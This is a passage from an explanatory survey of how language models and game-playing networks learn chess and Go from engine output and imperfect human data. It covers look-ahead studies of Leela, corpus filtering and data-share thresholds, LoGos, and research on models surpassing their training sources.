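Another group at Google DeepMind used a model closer to an ordinary language model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network from scratch, using the architecture of Gemini, Google's family of general language models. They trained it only on game data written as text, covering chess, Chess960 (a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position), Connect Four and Hex. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions, most of which Stockfish had analysed for one second. The model can't hold a conversation, because its training data contained no ordinary language.

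Given a position, this model lists the legal moves with an estimated value for each, names the best one and describes the board after a move. It can therefore play a whole game without another program to tell it which moves are legal or finish a won position. It rarely makes mistakes about the rules. Even on randomly generated boards unlike those in real games, the move it recommended was legal 99.6 percent of the time. Only about 10 percent of the positions it faced in test games were in its training data, and almost none were between moves 20 and 50.

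Without search, the model earned a rating of 2923. DeepMind's earlier ChessBench network scored 2926 in the same tournament, so the new model was no stronger despite having ten times as many parameters and training on several times as many positions. But the new model has to do more, since it plays four different games and keeps track of the board itself. The ratings came from matches against versions of Stockfish with known strengths, and Schultz and colleagues report no rating against people. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so the ChessBench network has ratings of 2299, 2895 and 2926 from three pools, although it plays equally well in all of them.

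### Do the networks look ahead?

A network could play well by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by working out inside the forward pass what will happen a few moves later. Researchers have studied this mainly in Leela's networks.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied puzzles in which the winning move makes sense only because of the move the player makes after the opponent replies. They ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its internal data for a single square with data from a slightly altered position. If this lowers the probability the network gives to the right move, the network must have been using information stored on that square. The square where the player's later move would land was unusually important. In one of the middle layers, replacing its data typically reduced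 the odds of the right move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. They also found a component that passes information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. A simple program that read the network's internal data could predict the later move with 92 percent accuracy.

These results show only that the network looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a later study of the same network, found signs that it had information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several alternative lines of play. How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

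The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the output of each layer of this network into a choice of move, skipping the later layers. They found thousands of puzzles that the network had solved in a middle layer but got wrong in the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on them, but its late layers replaced bold moves, typically sacrifices, with quiet and safe ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to weaken this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The search that produced its training targets would have put almost all the weight on the right move, so the errors came from what the network had learned rather than from the targets.

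Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation in more detail in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated each part of a Leela network with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many had a recognisable meaning, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. They then suppressed features one at a time to see which ones affected the choice of move. The network's top two moves in a position usually depended on different features, with an average overlap of only 7 percent. The network seems to assess candidate moves at the same time, whereas a conventional engine works through them one after another.

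In one position from the same study, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave the mating move a probability of only 29 percent and another move 36 percent. Any program that searches even one move ahead would have found the checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced the error to a white pawn near White's own king that had nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 92 percent, and suppressing the feature that detected the pawn had almost the same effect.

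### Positions unlike the training data

An engine such as Stockfish applies the same search to every position, including unusual ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) examined how much of this generality a network acquires. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's best moves in ChessBench, after removing positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, and positions where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed.

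The network learned the rules well, but it played poorly on boards with many extra pieces. In most kinds of unusual position, at least 96 percent of its moves were legal, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. It also solved 54.7 percent of unusual puzzles, compared with 58.8 percent of normal ones. On an artificial set of boards with several white rooks and up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were still legal. But its moves on those boards matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in ordinary test positions.

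Chess960 is a less extreme test, and the results depend on the opponent. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers think that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled pieces make them weaker too, while Stockfish searches as before. This network was a much weaker player than DeepMind's, so its results may not apply to stronger ones. But the smallest ChessBench network was also weaker in Chess960, with a rating of 1539 against programs, compared with 2054 in normal chess.

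Training on more engine output can fix some of this. Schultz and colleagues included 1.2 billion Chess960 positions in their training data. Their model matched the largest ChessBench network at normal chess and was 70 points stronger at Chess960.

### What search still adds

The network lacks some of the engine's skill because of how Ruoss and colleagues prepared the data. They gave every forced checkmate a win percentage of 100, so the network can't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. As a result, it may switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, and it sometimes draws or even loses a game it had practically won. It also can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time. Schultz and colleagues solved the first problem by including Stockfish's chosen move in the training text.

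The larger loss is that a network without search can't think longer about a harder position. The benefit of doing so shows up clearly when the same network plays with and without search:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| Board-game model of Schultz and colleagues | 2923 | 3209 (2,000 simulations) | 286 |

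A simulation follows one promising line of play to a new position and uses the network to judge it. The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament and the third from a different pool, so only the gains are roughly comparable. (Ruoss and colleagues describe the Leela network they tested as an older, convolutional design, but Sandmann and colleagues describe a network of the same name as a transformer.)

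With 2,000 simulations, the board-game model played about as well as Stockfish at level 19 of 20. That is probably better than any person, but this skill comes from the network and the search together. Schultz and colleagues warn that the model's rating is inaccurate because they estimated it on a scale for fast games, while the model took 12 minutes per move on average.

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without another program directing it. They wrote out search trees as text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions, and fine-tuned the model to produce such text before choosing a move. The model could then use more forward passes to choose each move, and it played better the more it wrote. In one position its first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after examining its three best candidates one step further.

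## Does a general language model pick up skill from machine output in its corpus?

The networks that learned chess from Stockfish and Leela were trained almost entirely on chess. A general language model's corpus mixes chess games with recipes, court judgments and forum arguments, and often doesn't indicate when an engine chose the moves. The model can learn from an engine's games only if they are in its corpus.

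### What reaches the corpus

Most of the text in a general corpus comes from ordinary web pages. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95 percent of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, come from the web, and less than 5 percent from smaller collections that are dense in knowledge. These categories don't show how much of the text programs produced, because a chess game on a forum counts as web text whether people or engines played it. But Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 percent of the tokens, so engine games probably supply far less.

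Developers filter web pages to keep readable prose, and their rules can easily remove machine output. A filter might keep only lines that end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and only pages that consist mostly of words. A chess record usually ends in a result such as 1-0, so this filter would delete its last line and probably the whole page. It would also remove a table of regression coefficients, which is mostly digits. A server log repeats one template thousands of times, so a rule against repetitive text would remove it too. Filters that delete duplicates are more helpful, since the small ChessBench network learned much less when common positions kept recurring. But a filter that compares whole pages won't remove the repeated positions in two games that share their first ten moves.

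Developers can also add data on purpose. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves, only from players rated 1800 or higher. Strong people and engines both pass that threshold, so the remark doesn't show that GPT-4 learned from machine output. Similarly, developers of science-oriented models add strings describing molecules or crystals, but these strings are only notation. The text is machine output only if a program calculated something in it, such as the molecule's energy.

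### An old model that plays chess

Chess is close to a natural experiment, because the web contains many game records and a model's play is easy to measure. The best-known case is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released by OpenAI in September 2023, which continues whatever text it receives, including the record of an unfinished game. When Ruoss and colleagues tested it alongside their ChessBench networks, it was rated 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5 percent of their test puzzles.

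That is a respectable result for a model not designed for chess. The AlphaZero network that proposes moves solved only 56.1 percent of the same puzzles without search. But the smallest ChessBench network, with 9 million parameters, solved 88.9 percent and had a rating of 2054 in the same pool. Training on a general corpus produced real skill at chess, though much less than training a tiny network on Stockfish's evaluations did.

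*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) puts the old model's rating at around 1700 and stresses that it predicts the next move directly, without reasoning in words. The model is therefore a good example of what next-token prediction can teach, but it is weak evidence of learning from engines, because games between good human players are enough to explain its rating. To show that engine games contributed, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, or find that it plays better than the people in its corpus. Outsiders can't run the training comparison because OpenAI has not released the data. It is also hard to judge from games against programs how the model would do against people.

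Chat models of the same period were far worse. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because in earlier tests it had struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move. On an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, while GPT-4 is rated 6 and a chat version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 is rated −250.

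These ratings partly measure how reliably the models make legal moves, because a model loses any game in which it attempts two illegal ones. GPT-4's first attempt at a move was legal 86.9 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get through 20 moves with at most one illegal attempt in about a quarter of its games. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose first attempts were legal 99.6 percent of the time, would do so in almost every game.

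GPT-4 had chess games in its pretraining data and still played badly in conversation. Training it as an assistant may have damaged the pretrained network's skill. Or the skill may have survived, but only for prompts that look like game records. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, gives some support to the second explanation. He reported in April 2026 that another chess leaderboard ranked models separately for "reasoning" and "continuation", and that the leaders of the two rankings were almost level at 1874 and 1810. If "continuation" means extending a game record, some recent models can still play well in that format.

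### General models in 2026

Newer models play much better when they write out their reasoning before they move. In November 2026 the highest-rated language model on the independent leaderboard was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243. It had played only 13 games at that setting, and the 95 percent interval ran from 2038 to 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. The leaderboard converts Gemini's rating to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a strong club player, about 750 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak.

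The independent leaderboard estimates these ratings from games against programs and other language models, and different tests can give very different ratings. The leaderboard rates o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at 1334, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated about 758 for o3 at low effort from games against an engine called Dragon. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. On the leaderboard, 20 entries for language models now have higher ratings than Maia-1100, although some of those ratings are based on only a few games.

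The improvement doesn't show that pretraining has taught the models more chess. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The independent leaderboard lists several models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Rating with reasoning | Rating with reasoning off or minimal |
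|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1866 | 328 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 | 487 |
| GPT-5 | 1085 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 645 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 378 | 103 |

Many of these ratings are rough. For example, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning comes from 17 games and could plausibly be anywhere between 657 and 1364. But the two ratings in each row belong to the same model, so most of the difference must come from the text it writes before moving. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer included chess in the reinforcement learning. The right-hand column doesn't measure pretraining alone, because these models have also learned to act as assistants. Still, no model that answers without reasoning has beaten GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1643 on this leaderboard.

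The written reasoning also seems to draw heavily on human chess. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash uses ideas such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. People developed these ideas and explained them in books long before engines became strong. Such reasoning is closer to the copied human reasoning that Christiano described than to direct prediction of an engine's moves.

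*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) separates the stages of training, which allows a more controlled experiment. It uses a 54-billion-token corpus of Lichess games for pretraining and a separate set of 156,000 chess puzzles for later training, so researchers can change one stage without changing the other. But the games come from an ordinary playing site, with average ratings spread evenly from 800 to 3000. The corpus can therefore show what a model learns from games of mixed quality, but not what an engine's output adds.

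### When a small share teaches nothing

A model may learn nothing from a small part of its corpus, even if training repeats that part many times. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with invented biographies, each giving a person's randomly chosen date and city of birth, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models from scratch on the mixture. They tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

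Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25 percent of the training text or less. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share was above 30 percent. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30 percent and about 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed share, small models learned almost nothing, and slightly larger ones learned most of the biographies.

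Much longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 percent, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, yet their accuracy stayed near zero. Frequent repetition is therefore not always enough for a model to learn something.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating the model's capacity as a limited budget. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the corpus, and each fact in them appears with frequency p within that share. If the model uses one more bit of capacity to store such facts, its average loss falls by about r · p. It could instead use that bit to predict web text better. The loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A · M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, so the gain from one more bit gets smaller as the model grows. Storing the facts is the better use of the bit when

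r · p > (1 − r) · α · A / M^(α+1)

Below that point, an ideal learner uses none of its capacity to store the biographies, because all of that capacity is more useful elsewhere. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in web text, so it has room to store rarer facts.

The formula also predicts how fast the minimum frequency should fall as models grow. From the loss on web text, the researchers estimated that α was about 0.283, so the minimum frequency should be inversely proportional to M^1.283. The exponent in their experiments was 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in web text. Larger models generally reached 60 percent accuracy on less popular subjects than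 smaller models did.

Biographies are an extreme case, because each fact is arbitrary and knowing one doesn't help with the next. In another experiment, the researchers took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with a very simple kind of machine output, calculations of the slope between two points. Each coordinate was a whole number from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million questions, so a small model could hardly memorise all the answers. The experiment still produced thresholds in both model size and the calculations' share of the training data. A rule that applies to every example can therefore be too rare in the data to learn, as a fact can.

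It is unclear where the threshold would lie for engine games. The formula depends on how often a particular thing recurs, so a model can learn something that recurs constantly even from a small share of the corpus. Knight forks appear in a great many chess games, while a particular way of holding a difficult endgame appears in very few. If the same reasoning applies to chess patterns, a general model would learn the common ones first and might never learn the rare ones that separate an engine from a good club player. Gu and colleagues expect the thresholds to be less obvious in real data, because its items vary widely in difficulty.

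Discarding data can get a model over the threshold. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5 percent. Keeping 56 percent raised it to 39.8 percent, but with 62.5 percent it was again near zero. The method suits facts that a model has to memorise, but it seems less promising for chess, where variety matters.

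Rewriting the facts more briefly worked even better. Gu and colleagues compressed real Wikipedia biographies into short strings giving a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these to the original text without raising the biographies' total share of the training data. When the short strings came to 30 percent of the original text's length, a model learned about 20 times as many facts. Chess notation is already very compact, so shortening it would gain little. Many programs produce longer output, such as logs, and adding a short summary of it might help.

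### Which player should the model predict?

Even a model that has learned both good and bad chess has to decide which one to predict. Suppose 1 percent of the games in a corpus are between engines and 99 percent are between amateurs. In a certain position, engines move a bishop 90 percent of the time and take a pawn 5 percent of the time. Amateurs move the bishop 20 percent of the time and take the pawn 50 percent of the time. A perfect predictor that has no clue about the players gives the bishop move a probability of

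0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.207

The model gives the pawn capture that amateurs play a probability of about 0.5, so it will usually play that move, even though it can predict the bishop move an engine would make. If a rating tag at the top of the game shows that both players are engines, the probability of the bishop move rises to 0.9.

Earlier moves can give the model some of the same information as a tag. Suppose an engine is twice as likely as an amateur to play each of them. The odds that the players are engines start at 1 to 99 and double with every move, so after ten moves they are 1,024 to 99. The probability that this is an engine game is now 91 percent, and the model gives the bishop move a probability of 0.84. To reach these probabilities, it has to estimate the players' strength from their moves.

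In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen found an estimate of player skill in the activations of small networks trained to predict the next character in chess games. He then identified the change in activations that corresponds to greater skill, and adding it during play raised a network's win rate by up to 2.6 times. The network therefore normally played below its ability, because it was predicting the moves of ordinary players. These networks learned only from chess, so the result doesn't show that a general model keeps track of skill in the same way.

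Some developers label the games in the training text. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes training data in which each game is a single line that begins with the result, or with the result and both players' ratings. One of its collections had 11,291 games with an average rating of about 1,815, and another had 2.19 million games by players rated above 2000. When the data includes ratings, a user can ask for strong play by writing high ratings at the start of the line. A cruder solution is to leave out weak players, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. This gives the model less bad play to imitate, but the model still can't distinguish a player rated 1800 from one rated 2800 without further clues.

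Engine games have the same problem if the engines differ in strength. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) created a corpus of 1,050 games by having Stockfish 18 play 50 games against each of 21 versions of itself with different skill settings. The full-strength engine played White in half of the games. A model that learns from them has to predict excellent moves for one side and often worse moves for the other. Without a label, it must work out which side is stronger. A heading would help little if it listed both players only as "Stockfish".

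A tag can also conflict with the moves that follow it. Suppose a game's tag leads a model to assign a 99 percent probability to one side being an engine, and that side then makes two blunders, each ten times as likely from an amateur. The odds that it is an engine fall from 99:1 to about even. This inference is sensible in a real corpus, where some tags are wrong. But when the model itself plays a game under such a tag, it also treats its own earlier moves as evidence, so a few mistakes could lead it to predict more.

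### Go-engine data in a general model

Researchers can avoid both small shares and missing labels by choosing the engine data themselves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for the board game Go in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. They did all the Go training after pretraining, starting from two models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and called the resulting models LoGos.

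Written explanations of how to choose a Go move are much scarcer than game records. Ma and colleagues took 10 million positions from over 5 million games by strong amateurs and professionals. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, searched each position and returned up to ten good moves, with likely continuations and estimated chances of winning. A program turned this output into text with a fixed pattern: the player to move, several candidate moves and what might follow them, then the best move with its win rate. The researchers fine-tuned the models on this text, 100,000 human comments on Go positions, and a large amount of worked reasoning in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

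Next, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers for each position, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. KataGo's analysis determined the scores. An answer could earn up to 1 point for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of the top ten. Any other answer in the right format earned 0.1. The model also had to estimate the win rate, and lost points if its estimate was far from KataGo's.

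LoGos was tested on 1,000 positions, and a move counted as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. Its two models scored between 60 and 70 percent after fine-tuning, and later the smaller reached 88.1 percent and the larger 88.6 percent. The best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3 percent. For comparison with people, KataGo's developers have trained networks to imitate human players of different strengths. The one that plays like a beginner scored 67.4 percent, and the one that plays like top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8 percent.

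Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays about as well as professionals. The test only weakly supports this, because even the imitation beginner gets two thirds of the answers right. The larger LoGos model beat the imitation professional by only eight positions, which is less than the sampling error. The researchers did find a correlation of 0.92 between programs' test scores and their tournament ratings. They also had LoGos play whole games against other programs, including one that they describe as comparable to mid-level professionals. But their comparison with professionals relies on programs that imitate people or match their strength. Even if the claim is right, LoGos has only reached the level of good professionals and has not surpassed the best.

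The form of the engine data made a large difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model to name only the next move, without the candidates and continuations, it never reached 50 percent, even after reinforcement learning. This agrees with ChessBench, where the best move alone was the least useful training target. Models given reinforcement learning without any earlier Go training never reached the score of the imitation beginner.

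Adding Go examples to the fine-tuning mixture did little harm to other abilities. Without them, a model scored 97.0 percent on a mathematics test and 61.9 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. With 10 million of them, it scored 97.4 and 60.6 percent. LoGos beat Qwen's own assistant models of the same size on the general tests with one exception, although Ma and colleagues say it beat them on every test. The smaller LoGos scored 37.9 percent on the science questions, while Qwen's model scored 39.9 percent.

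LoGos explains its moves in words, but the explanations are less reliable than the moves. Strong amateur players judged 226 of its answers and found 218 of the moves correct, but only 121 of those moves came with a correct explanation. The other explanations were wrong or too vague to judge, such as remarks in the opening about building a strong position. This suggests that LoGos sometimes finds a good move in a way that its written reasoning doesn't describe.

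LoGos also got worse as games became longer. It received only the list of moves, so it had to infer the position of the stones, including any captures. When Ma and colleagues added a grid showing the current board and repeated the training, accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves.

Queen, a chess model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, uses a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero to read the position. A language model then turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Queen has a rating of 2697, and the Leela network on its own has a rating of 2987. Without that network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen's strength therefore comes from the network its developers attached, and hardly at all from chess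 that the language model had learned from text.

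## Can a model do better than the sources it learned from?

A model must do more than copy accurately to achieve transcendence, which means scoring higher than every source of its training data. Most research on this concerns groups of fallible people, but the same reasoning applies to programs.

### Why exact copying falls short

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define the idea formally. Their setting has k sources. For each input x, such as a chess position, one source picked at random supplies the output y, and source i gives output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward measures how good each output is, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function, so minimising the cross-entropy makes it equal to the average of its sources:

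f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Transcendence means that the model earns more than the best single source, or R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

Sampling from this model at temperature 1 can never achieve that. The average reward of a mixture is the average of the sources' rewards, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three sources answer 50, 60 and 70 percent of the questions correctly, the model answers 60 percent correctly, as if it picked a source at random for each question.

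At a low temperature, the software picks the most probable output almost every time, which works like a vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature lets a model beat its best source exactly when always picking the most probable output would beat that source. For example, a source might answer every question correctly 60 percent of the time and spread its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, giving each a probability of 4 percent. A model that reproduces these probabilities scores 60 percent at temperature 1, about 96 percent at temperature 0.5, and 100 percent if it always gives the most probable answer.

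The right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it falls short of a majority. It can win even when no source prefers it. For example, one source might give the right answer 40 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while a second source does the same with a different wrong answer. Each source is usually wrong, but their average gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each wrong answer 30 percent.

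Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the sources still score 60 percent overall, but are right 90 percent of the time on half of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. When they are wrong on the second half, they all give the same wrong answer. A model that samples answers in the same proportions still scores 60 percent. If the temperature is so low that the model always gives the most probable answer, it scores 100 percent on the first half but zero on the second, where it gives the shared wrong answer every time. Its overall score falls to 50 percent.

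### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters from scratch on games between people on Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training text contained the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or board positions. Each model then played 300 games against three weakened levels of Stockfish, and none against people. The researchers estimated the models' ratings from these games, having measured the ratings of the Stockfish levels in games against programs that imitate people.

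At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its data. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, put the average player at around 1500, so the successful models were only about average. They say the experiment was inspired by Maia 1, a network that consistently plays at about 1500 despite being trained to imitate players rated 1100 to 1200.

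The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to analyse 100 games played by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. This fits the way weak players can lose, playing reasonably for most of a game and then blundering at a critical moment. If they blunder at different moments, the most common move usually avoids the blunder.

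Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data was less varied. They measured variety by the entropy of the moves that people chose in common positions, and this entropy fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This is plausible, though three datasets can't establish it. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position occurs only once. In those positions there is no majority move to learn, so the network has to generalise from similar positions, which the theory doesn't cover.

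The experiment shows that a model can surpass its sources by removing their scattered mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say it gives no evidence that the model found solutions a human expert could not have devised.

### Sources that know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of scattered mistakes skill denoising. They add two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill selection, it relies on whichever sources know the subject, and in skill generalization, it combines facts that no single source has all of. To study all three, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts, such as where a character called Glimmerhold died. Because the names are fictional, a pretrained model can't already know the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on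 paragraphs that simulated sources wrote about this world.

In the denoising experiment, each source knew 20 percent of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. GPT-2, trained on the writing of 100 such sources, answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. On a typical fact, about 20 sources agreed on the truth, while the other 80 mostly contradicted one another. Each source repeated its own false beliefs consistently, so choosing the most common answer worked only because different sources had different false beliefs.

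Selection can work without a vote. Take a lawyer who is right about law 90 percent of the time and about cryptography 30 percent of the time, and a cryptographer with the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text about their own field, a model sampling at temperature 1 gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 percent. If they wrote equally about both fields, it gets only 60 percent. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

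E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is each source's expected reward on question x, g is the share of the text on x that each source wrote, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better source on a question must also tend to be the one that writes more about it. In the experiment, sources that each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts were enough for near-perfect accuracy, provided there were many of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

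Programs seem well suited to selection because a calculator produces only arithmetic and a chess engine produces only chess. A model that learned from both would beat either program on a combined test, but without being any better than the calculator at arithmetic. Selection also fails within a single field if the weaker sources write most of the text. If amateurs play 99 percent of the chess games in a corpus, the expression above is negative, and sampling from the model can't beat the engine.

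Generalization was much harder. For example, a question might ask who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, when one source gives the place and another gives its governor. To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual sources could have worked out. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 percent of the questions that combined knowledge from different sources. Guessing the most common suitable answer scores 20 percent. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it scored over 60 percent, because each step was then a fact that some source contained.

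Abreu and colleagues also work out when an ideal learner would combine facts instead of memorising finished answers. They assume the learner uses the smallest lookup table that fits the data. A table of finished answers needs one entry per two-step example, while a table of single facts needs one entry per fact, plus a fixed amount of extra space for the ability to combine them. Combining is the simpler solution once the two-step examples outnumber the facts by more than that fixed amount. In the experiment, 80,000 examples outnumbered 54,500 facts, yet the model still got about two thirds of the questions wrong. Either the ability to combine facts takes a lot of extra space, or real networks don't tend towards the simplest solution as strongly as the theory assumes.

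### Learning from wrong labels

Image classifiers provided an earlier and more extreme example of denoising. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Out of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were right, and each wrong label appeared about 10 times. The best network still recognised over 90 percent of new digits.

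This robustness requires more correct labels as the share of errors grows, and it has a limit. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. When the errors favoured particular wrong digits, the networks still did well as long as the right label was the most common by at least a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for certain networks with unlimited data. If errors are equally likely to produce any wrong label, the networks reach the best possible accuracy whenever the probability of an error is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of labels. For ten digits the limit is 90 percent, where the right label is no more common than any other.

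*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random and consistent errors in program-generated text. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on corpora in which each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another the same false rule produced all the incorrect solutions to problems of a given type. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give half its probability to the correct solution and split the other half among the possible incorrect ones.

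A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability it split between correct and incorrect solutions when the errors were random, but only 49 percent when they followed a consistent false rule. It therefore did not favor the correct solution in the second case, and smaller models did not favor it in either. Krestnikov had earlier reported larger effects by comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution at a time, and has withdrawn several of those claims. That method can overstate the effect because, if twelve incorrect solutions share half of the probability, the correct one is more likely than each of them even though it has only half of the total.

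At low temperature, though, the vote works because of this split. When the models wrote out whole solutions and always chose the most probable character, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of the test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for the one trained with the false rule. Neither model was clearly more accurate than its training data, in which half of the solutions were correct, and models of this size never got multi-step arithmetic right.

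The model also preferred the false rule more often when that rule was more common. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when the rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent of pairs when it supplied 80 percent. But with another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the model preferred the correct solution by a small margin. A model can therefore sometimes correct consistent errors, though Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

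### Which errors of a program can average out?

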